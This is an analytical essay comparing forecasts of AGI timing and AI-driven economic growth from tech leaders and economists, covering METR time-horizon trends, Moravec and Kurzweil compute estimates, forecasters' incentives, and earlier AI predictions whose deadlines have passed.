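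The December 2025 forecast, whose deadline falls in June 2027, is compatible with 4% growth in 2027 only if a single quarter counts as "double-digit growth". If US output grew at an annualised rate of 10% in one quarter of that year and 2.1% in each of the other three, the economy would end the year 4% larger. But Musk presented double-digit growth as a step towards triple digits, which does not fit a one-quarter jump followed by a return to 2%. If he meant a full year of double-digit growth, he had in effect abandoned the forecast by September, though he did not say so and "maybe even more" allows for growth above 4%.

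The forecast of a tenfold increase by March 2036 does not strictly contradict any of the later ones, because growth could start slowly and then speed up. But if the later forecasts are right, the tenfold increase will be much harder to achieve. If the world economy grows by 4% a year for the first two years, it will have to grow by 32% a year for the remaining eight. If it takes five years to double, it will have to grow fivefold in the next five, or by 38% a year. If it takes seven years to double, it will have to grow by 71% a year for the remaining three.

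If growth reached 100% in 2031 and stayed there, the economy would be 32 times as large after five years, so the forecast of a tenfold increase by 2036 would be far too low. The forecasts of triple-digit growth and a tenfold increase could both be right only if growth fell back quickly after reaching 100%, or reached it several years after 2031.

Musk probably lowered his forecast between March, when he said "ten times", and September, when he said "more than double". Both forecasts could be true, but growing tenfold in ten years means growing 26% a year, which would double the economy in three years. If he still expected that, he would have had little reason to mention only a doubling within ten years. His forecast of a doubling in five to seven years is more ambitious than September's, but he may have made it earlier. Semana's *Elon Musk describe las transformaciones que viviría la humanidad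 en cinco años* reported it in October but doesn't say when he made it.

Musk has also endorsed forecasts higher than his own recent ones. He endorsed Douglas's post about economic doublings. On 29 August he told Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, "You are right" when she predicted real growth approaching double digits, though less than three weeks later his own guess was 4%.

### Heads of other AI companies

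| Person | Statement | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could bring growth of 10% to 15% | 10% to 15% | 5.0 to 7.3 years |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Ten times the Industrial Revolution, perhaps ten times as fast | About 7% to 27%, depending on the reading | 2.9 to 10 years |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | World growth of 10% is the real benchmark for AI | 10%, as a standard | 7.3 years |
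| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Growth ahead looks "astonishing" | None given | None |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, investor and former OpenAI researcher | Growth could be 30% "and beyond" | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | "Economic doublings" in the 2030s | 15% for two doublings, 100% for ten | 1 to 5 years |
| Cathie Wood, investor | Real growth heading "toward double digit territory" | Approaching 10% | Just over 7 years |
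| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla | Growth stays on its usual path | About 2% | 35 years |

Amodei told the New York Times in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year, as Moll and Imas note. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he considers sustained growth of 10% to 20% possible. At 20%, an economy doubles every 3.8 years. In another essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes 20% growth in developing countries as a dream scenario, with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Poor countries can grow faster by adopting what richer ones already use, so 20% growth there is a less radical claim than 20% in the United States.

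All of these figures describe what could happen, as do Amodei's early dates for powerful AI. Economists at his company are more cautious, and only their extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, as Moll and Imas point out. Amodei's 10% to 15% therefore describes that scenario more than the company's overall expectations.

Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster. The growth rate this implies depends on how big and how fast the Industrial Revolution was. If it doubled British output per person in a century, the same change at ten times the speed would take ten years, or 7.2% growth a year. If "ten times bigger" also means ten times the gain, output per person would become 11 times as large in that decade, which requires 27% a year. His comparison could equally be about how much AI changes the way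 people live, rather than about GDP.

Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella offered a standard for judging AI rather than a prediction. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025, he dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%, about three times its usual rate. One advantage of this standard is that the result is published by statistical offices rather than AI companies. It also suited Microsoft, because at the time OpenAI was due to stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once OpenAI reached AGI.

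Altman has been less precise. In a blog post that same month, he wrote that "the economic growth in front of us looks astonishing", but he gave no rate or date. Almost any acceleration could therefore prove him right. Growth of 5% a year, for example, would astonish most economists, though it would disappoint many people in the AI industry.

### Aschenbrenner, Douglas and Wood

Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead could bring growth of "30%/year and beyond". The essay was published in 2024, two years before the investor letter that prompted Musk's reply. Open Philanthropy's threshold for "explosive growth" is also 30% a year. Ten years of growth at that rate would make an economy almost 14 times as large, compared with the tenfold increase Musk gave.

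In a post reprinted in *Elon Musk Says, "The AI Riptide Is Already Underway"* (Tiarsmith, 2026), Wood wrote that AI systems had processed 25 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that language models work with, as a year earlier. She predicted that the increase was "likely to push real GDP growth per year toward double digit territory", and complained that many of her clients did not understand this. Those clients invest in companies that would profit if she is right, and her firm, ARK, compiles the token figure itself. "Toward" is vague, since a rise in growth from 2% to 5% would qualify.

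ARK's published outlook for 2026 gives a lower figure of 6% to 8% for nominal growth, which includes inflation. With inflation at 3.7%, the rate in the second quarter of 2026, nominal growth of 8% would mean real growth of only about 4%. However, ARK builds its figure from productivity growth of 5% to 7% and labour-force growth of about 1%, which add up to 6% to 8% before inflation. ARK must therefore be assuming that prices will barely rise on average. If so, its outlook is not far below Wood's post, but it also depends on inflation falling far below the second-quarter rate.

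### Karpathy's case for ordinary growth

Karpathy expects AGI within about ten years but doesn't expect it to cause a jump in GDP. In the October 2025 podcast where he gave that timeline, he told Patel that growth would probably stay at about 2%. He argued that computers and smartphones changed a great deal, but their arrival isn't visible in a chart of GDP because they spread slowly and improved along the way. He expects the same of AI, which he sees as the latest stage in the centuries-long automation of work.

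Patel objected that AGI would be different because it would replace workers themselves, and that growth had risen sharply once before, in the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy replied that he saw no precedent for a sudden jump. His point about smartphones is a good argument against forecasts for a single year, such as Musk's for 2027, but it is weaker as a forecast for the 2040s. If steady automation has kept growth at 2%, a technology that automates work much faster could raise growth, even without a visible jump.

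### How AI insiders differ from economists

Moll and Imas cite a compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham as evidence that AI insiders commonly predict double-digit growth. An extended version, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), lists 14 published studies, mostly by economists at universities, banks and international organisations. The table groups the studies by their forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, using the midpoint of any range, and shows the resulting growth rate for an economy that would otherwise grow by 2%.

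| Addition to annual growth | Studies | Total annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 points | 6 | 2.0% to 2.5% | 28 to 35 years |
| 0.5 to 1.5 points | 4 | 2.5% to 3.5% | 20 to 28 years |
| 2.5 to 2.8 points | 2 | 4.5% to 4.8% | 15 to 16 years |
| About 16 points or more | 2 | 18% and 30% | 4.2 and 2.6 years |

The compendium lists the two highest figures, 18% and 30%, as additions to growth, but the summaries beneath them describe total growth rates, so the true additions are a few points smaller. Some of the studies forecast GDP, while others forecast output per worker or total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In one OECD study, the same AI gains add 0.25 to 0.6 points to total factor productivity growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per worker. These differences are small compared with the gap between the bottom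 two rows of the table.

Amodei's figure of 10% to 15% falls in that gap. It would require AI to add 8 to 13 points to US growth, and no study on the list has a result close to that. Musk's guess for 2027 would require AI to add 2 points. Ten of the studies forecast a smaller contribution, even as an average over several years, and most also forecast a gradual start. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts AI's largest contribution in any year at 0.2 points, in 2032.

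Musk's 20% to 30% level effect is much closer to optimistic economists' forecasts. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek calculated in 2023 that if AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and those workers account for 60% of the economy, output rises by 18%. They assumed this would take ten years, and that AI would then also speed up innovation. In a 2024 study for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, GDP is almost 30% higher after a decade. If Musk's gain also takes about ten years, he and these economists largely agree about AI without robots.

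AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of additional annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%, and calculates that the gap between the lowest and highest approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035. For the US economy, whose output the article charts, that figure makes sense only as a total over the decade, because a $30 trillion economy would produce about $414 trillion a year after ten years of 30% growth.

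O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the forecasts diverge largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. They add that the low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models, such as GPT-4 from 2023. Cunningham's list supports them. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is the lowest, expects AI to affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Korinek made one of the low forecasts in 2023, but he also co-wrote the study that reaches 18% growth. The main difference is that the study assumes machines can do all work within 20 years.

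But assumptions about AGI can't be the whole explanation. Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding and still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, a little above Musk's guess for 2027. In *The Great Inflection?*, an earlier debate in Asterisk, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy discussed what would happen once AI had automated most of the tasks people do. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%. Clancy also thought growth would very likely pick up, but he gave explosive growth only a 10% to 20% chance.

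AI insiders also disagree with one another. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast expected economists to call a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 insanely high and AI people to call it insanely low. The 30% figure in Cunningham's list comes from GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not predict that US growth will average 30% over the next ten years. He says the model produces such rates under some reasonable assumptions, but he expects them to take longer to arrive and isn't sure the model is right.

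## How technology leaders arrive at their forecasts

Most forecasts of AGI combine a trend with a threshold. The forecaster picks something that has grown exponentially, such as computing power, decides what level of it would match a person, and works out when the trend will reach that level. The date can be wrong because the trend changes or because the threshold was set too high or too low. Forecasts of economic growth also require an estimate of how machines' abilities would affect economic output, and technology leaders usually say much less about this.

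### Computing power and the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known early forecasts of this kind. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, began with the retina, because its work resembles that of a computer vision program. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports on edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such report, so matching the retina would take

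1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that ratio and got 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the whole brain. He had once scaled by number of neurons instead and got a tenth as much, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s.

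In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's estimate. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023, and the computing power of ten billion brains by about 2049.

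Kurzweil's law is that each generation of technology helps to build the next. In his model, V is computing power per dollar, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and N is spending on computing:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV.

In Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to how much already exists, so constant spending produces exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising. Kurzweil found this pattern in 49 machines from the twentieth century. Their speed per dollar doubled every three years at first, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He accepted that any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually runs out, but he argued that a new one had replaced it each time.

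The formula he fitted to these data implies that computing power per dollar should have grown 2.1-fold a year between 2015 and 2025. Tim Genewein of the DeepMind Institute puts the actual figure for the past decade at about 1.5-fold a year, according to ITHome. Over ten years, the formula's rate would produce a gain of about 1,500-fold, while Genewein's produces one of 58-fold. Hardware has kept improving exponentially, but the acceleration the law is named for seems to have stopped.

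Kurzweil also claimed that even a large error in the brain estimate would move his dates by only a few years. Using Moravec's much lower estimate in Kurzweil's formula makes the date about seven years earlier. If growth were 1.5-fold a year, the same change would make it 13 years earlier.

Kurzweil called enough hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He thought the most promising way to get the software was to scan a brain and copy its design. Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power he attributed to the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support because nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth might also have seemed plausible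 if Moravec's estimate had been ten times higher.

Moravec's history of AI research is better evidence that computing power matters. Computers became far cheaper from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers moved from $10 million supercomputers to $10,000 workstations, so their programs had barely more power in 1990 than in 1960. When the available power rose in the 1990s, machines began to read text and recognise speech. A forecaster looking only at the price of computing would have missed the thirty-year stall caused by budgets.

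### Training compute and time horizons

More recent forecasts also account for growth in spending. Genewein estimates that the "effective" computing power behind AI has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade. Each year, hardware performance per dollar improved 1.5-fold, algorithms became 3 times as efficient, and spending grew 2.5-fold, which together make about 11-fold growth. If this continues, he calculates, a cognitive task that takes $1 billion of computing today will cost about $1,000 in ten years. This millionfold drop follows from the trend even though higher spending doesn't make a task cheaper, because hardware and algorithms together improve 4.5-fold a year, or 3.4 million-fold in a decade.

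Spending is the least likely of the three to keep growing at its current rate. A budget of $10 billion that grows 2.5-fold a year would reach $95 trillion after ten years, close to the world's current annual output. Genewein himself lists shortages of data, electricity and chips as possible bottlenecks, as well as diminishing returns from larger models.

Forecasters then have to translate effective computing power into what an AI system can do. The measure they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's researchers time human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each AI model, they fit a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.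 A two-hour horizon means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes human experts two hours, though the AI may finish it much faster.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated doubling times of 196.5 days for the full series, 130.8 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and extends each trend to a working month (160 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

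| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (trend since 2019) | February 2028 | February 2030 |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | February 2027 | January 2028 |

The newsletter Understanding AI also arrived at 2028 for month-long tasks, using a doubling time of six or seven months. The dates for year-long tasks span roughly the same period as the AGI dates of Amodei, Legg and Hassabis, so part of their disagreement could come from which years of the trend they trust. Growth could also be faster than exponential. METR (2026) notes that an AGI would arguably have an infinite horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches, but that there is little data on how sharply growth would speed up.

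These trends rest on less data than the smooth curve suggests. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counts only 14 tasks in the range of task lengths that mattered for the leading models of the time. Most of them were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies train their models for anyway. Succeeding on one or two more tasks would have lengthened a model's horizon significantly.

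The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. A trend line that includes the shorter tasks may exaggerate how fast models will improve on longer ones.

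In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, which almost any definition of AGI includes.

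In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations from METR's chart with agents' performance on research tasks at Google and OpenAI. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for badly specified tasks. The extrapolations give figures 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had warned of a gap between its tests and real work, because its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and knowledge built up over time.

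Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Progress looks faster at lower reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and that it reached 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Because agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, the horizon at that level of success more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. The 80% figure is probably more relevant to forecasts that depend on AI working without supervision.

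### What insiders see

Heads of AI companies can see models months before the public does and can watch how much those models help with research. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this help at Anthropic. It found that scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* About 80% of the acceleration could be due to AI, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If so, AI was adding about 0.7 years of progress, at the old pace, to every calendar year.

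Staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress less than doubled, so either they overestimated the benefit, or something other than their own work, such as computing power for experiments, limited the research, or both.

Access to unreleased models does seem to give insiders real information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the models METR examined had finished training between July and October, so insiders were months ahead of everyone else. That lead can't explain the gap of most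 of a decade between Amodei's dates and Karpathy's.

Outsiders also can't check how the insiders interpret what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other kinds of spending could still have contributed.

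Many insiders also argue that AI research will soon speed itself up without limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates this from the claim that AI will soon automate AI research. After METR's report, he became much more confident of early automation but only moderately more confident of runaway progress. In his account, better AI does more research, which produces better AI. This loop has already roughly doubled the pace of research without running short of computing power, which he takes as evidence against economists who expected tight limits from the start. A shortage could still slow research later, when there are far more AI researchers for each chip.

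### The Industrial Revolution and "applied intelligence"

Hassabis argues by analogy when he compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, but ten times as big and perhaps ten times as fast. Genewein makes a related argument when he describes AI as the industrialisation of cognition, with mental work produced at scale like factory goods. Growth rose permanently after machines took over much of the work of muscles. If machines now take over thinking, growth could rise again, and sooner, because copying software is quicker than building steam engines. The analogy is a good reason not to treat 2% growth as fixed, but it rests on one case and doesn't show that the change would be ten times as big or ten times as fast.

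Kurzweil tried to quantify a similar argument. He claimed that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Nobody can check this, because nobody can measure a year of progress. Output per person in the leading economies can be measured, and its growth did not speed up as growth in computing power did. It rose by about 2% a year during the twentieth century, which made it seven times as large, while computing power per dollar rose about 250 trillion-fold by Kurzweil's formula.

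This history is also a problem for Musk's premise, in the December 2025 post that ForkLog reprints, that "applied intelligence" is a proxy for economic growth. If he means that the two grow at the same rate, and effective computing power measures intelligence, the economy should already be growing about elevenfold a year. He could reasonably reply that most computing power is not intelligence, and that intelligence counts only once someone uses it. But the obvious way to measure intelligence in use is by what it produces, which makes the premise nearly circular.

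The argument for rapid growth is more convincing for AI that can do everything people do. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter by the president's economists, cites the economist Robin Hanson's conclusion that such AI would cause explosive growth, but then analyses specialised AI instead. Software that does only office work is much closer to specialised AI, which may be why Musk's largest forecasts include robots.

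Musk also guessed, in a podcast released on 30 November 2025, that within three years AI and robotics would raise output faster than the money supply, causing deflation, as Pringle (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*. US inflation was then about 3% and real growth about 2%, so spending in dollars was rising by about 5% a year, and output would have to grow faster than that for prices to fall. The forecast also depends on the Federal Reserve allowing deflation, because a central bank that targets 2% inflation can keep prices from falling by creating money faster when output rises faster.

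### A billion robots

Musk called his estimate that AI would add 20% to 30% to the world economy "my rough estimate", according to Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026). His robot forecast is easier to test because it has parts. He told the G20 meeting that there might be a billion humanoid robots within ten years and that each might produce five times as much as a person, NDTV Profit reported. That is equivalent to 5 billion extra workers. The world's labour force is about 3.6 billion, so total labour would rise by a factor of

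(3.6 + 5) / 3.6 = 2.4.

A labour force of 3.7 billion would change this only slightly.

Output would rise less than labour if the new workers had to share the existing buildings, machines and power stations. With labour's share of income at 0.6, a standard formula gives a rise in output of 2.4^0.6, or about 1.7-fold, when labour grows 2.4-fold and other capital stays fixed. If other capital grows as fast as labour, output also rises 2.4-fold. Over ten years, these increases amount to growth of 5.4% and 9.1% a year.

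| Assumption | Output, other capital fixed | Output, other capital keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion robots, each worth five workers | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The same, but half of human workers stop working | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 billion robots, each worth one worker | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 million robots, each worth five workers | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Musk's claim that AI and robots will "more than double" the world economy does follow from his own numbers. Even with other capital fixed, multiplying 1.7 by his 20% to 30% gain from AI gives an economy 2.0 to 2.2 times its present size. The sum depends on several assumptions, though:

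- Factories build an average of 100 million robots a year, roughly as many as all the cars and trucks the world makes, and none wear out.
- Each robot really does the work of five people. A robot that never stopped would work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so it would also have to be about 20% faster than a person, with no time for charging or repairs.
- Robots can replace the average worker in every kind of job, including teaching, nursing and management.
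- People keep working as much as before.
- Energy, land and raw materials don't run short, and customers want the extra output.
- Labour's share stays at 0.6, with robots counted as labour even though their owners receive the income.

The result depends most on the number of robots and how much each one produces. If each robot does the work of one person instead of five, and Musk is right about everything else, the gain falls from 70–140% to 20–30%. The calculation also doesn't cover triple-digit growth, which would require the robot population to keep growing extraordinarily fast.

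### Incentives

Forecasts of early AGI and rapid growth benefit the people who make them. Musk, for example, sells both the AI and the robots in his forecast. Such forecasts help companies raise money and sell shares, and Anthropic had what Newsroom America called a blockbuster stock market listing shortly before METR's November update. They also give company heads more influence over regulation and attract researchers who want to be present when AGI arrives.

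Economists have found that incentives affect even professional forecasters, whose predictions are scored regularly. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) found that the forecasters who stood to gain most from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that stock analysts who were more optimistic than their peers had better careers, even after allowing for accuracy. Heads of AI companies gain from both publicity and optimism, and their forecasts are scored far less regularly.

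We have little direct evidence on AI executives, because they are few and most of their deadlines have not passed. The evidence is also mixed. Jensen Huang, who sells chips to AI companies, opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown, as his commercial interest would suggest. But Brockman did not say that he thought AGI had arrived until September, after the amended Microsoft deal had removed OpenAI's strongest contractual reason to say so. His timing is only modest evidence against the view that executives make such statements for financial reasons, because an earlier declaration might have started a legal fight.

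Some leaders and their employees also behave as if they believe what they say. Legg has kept the same forecast date since about 2011, long before there was an AI boom to profit from. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI was using agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey, the median respondent said that keeping the agents for three months would be worth giving up 30% of the team's computing power. Researchers there may share their employer's optimism and own stock in it, but few would offer to give up that much computing power for a tool they thought was mostly hype.

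Amodei's request for a slowdown seems to go against the commercial interests of a company that sells AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company supported the request, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also published internal measurements of how well its models predict text, and he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz treats this as a real sacrifice. It is less clear that calling for a slowdown hurts these companies, because a pause that binds everyone can protect those already in front, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it.

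The forecasts could be sincere and still be inaccurate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely than those who doubt it to found, join or stay at an AI company. The heads of these companies would therefore expect AGI earlier than equally well-informed people elsewhere, even if none of them exaggerated.

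## Earlier forecasts whose dates have passed

Computer scientists have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and several of the best-known dates passed decades ago. Some other AI milestones came years earlier than experts expected, and a 1930 forecast of economic growth was almost exactly right. The table lists the AI forecasts as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
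|---|---|---|---|
| Turing (1950): computers often pass for human in five-minute conversations | About 2000 | 2024 | 24 years late |
| Simon and Newell (1957): a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell (1957): a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 | 29 or 59 years late |
| Simon (1965): machines can do any work | 1985 | Not yet | 41 years so far |
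| Good (1965): a machine far surpasses any person | 2000 | Not yet, unless Musk is right | 26 years so far |
| Minsky (1967): AI "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Not yet, on most definitions | 29 years so far |
| Minsky, as quoted in 1970: average human intelligence | 1978 | Not yet, on most definitions | 48 years so far |
| Hut (1997): a computer beats the best Go players | 2097 or later | 2016 | At least 81 years early |
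| Hinton (2016): deep learning outperforms radiologists | 2021 | Only at some tasks | 5 years so far |
| Musk (2024): AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Missed | At least 11 months |
| Amodei (2025): AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Close at Anthropic, far off elsewhere | Depends on scope |
| Altman (2025): agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Partly | No clear test |

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

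Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs, including one that played chess. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a speech in Pittsburgh that the two had prepared together, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics found valuable. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs by then. They expected the range of problems machines could handle to become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but gave no date for this except "a visible future" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957*, 2020).

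Chess took almost four times as long as they had predicted. In 1968 the strongest programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an anonymous online archive of failed AI forecasts. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, almost 40 years after the speech. Some people had expected the forecast to fail. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a contemporary who read about the program behind it and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess".

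Computing power explains much of the error. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the brain's power, or roughly 3 trillion instructions per second. An IBM 704, one of the fastest computers of 1957, ran about 40,000. Deep Blue was therefore around 80 million times faster, a gain of 26 doublings. Over 40 years, that is one doubling every 18 months. To make the same gain in ten years, computers would have had to double in speed every four and a half months. Simon and Newell hoped to need much less computing power, because they expected heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which moves to ignore, to make up for slow hardware. Deep Blue had good heuristics too, but it also examined around 200 million positions a second.

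How late the theorem came depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been unsolved since the 1930s. If that result counts, the prediction came true 29 years late. A critic could object that few people outside the field had heard of the conjecture, and require something like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 has passed every technical check so far. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which software can check each step of an argument. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out, Lean can confirm that a file proves the claim written at the top, but not that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis, so reviewers had to check both. On 21 November,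 the day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had run the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. A press report that nobody had checked the proof by 23 November was therefore out of date.

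Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a separate series of tests by 27 November. Anthropic has also used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, which should make it easier to study. The groups' certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge says his method also proves a more general version.

Mathematicians have verified the proof, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands it yet, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* explains that the institute's rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny.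 When Alpöge made his announcement, OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not fully vetted it.

Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover the theorem as well as prove it. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. He found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work on whole numbers, and Claude then worked out crucial steps that he has not yet mastered. An earlier result fits the prediction's wording better, though the theorem is much less important. In August, Anthropic described how Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had, without being asked, improved a long-standing related result. On either result, the prediction came true about 59 years after its deadline.

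The forecast about music has no agreed test, but it too arguably came true about 30 years late. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach, though the listeners were not a panel of critics. On lenient readings, computers met the predictions about chess, theorems and music within about a year of one another. The prediction about psychology has not come true. Psychologists build computer models, but they state most of their theories in words or as statistical relationships.

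### Forecasts of human-level machines

In a 1965 book on automation, Simon wrote that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can ...". This is a much larger claim than any of the four from 1957. It includes physical work, so it would remain unfulfilled even if Musk's August forecast of superhuman AI at "anything digital" came true.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". AGIRecord takes a generation to be 30 years, which puts the deadline in 1997. By 1982 Minsky was calling the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken", according to American Heritage.

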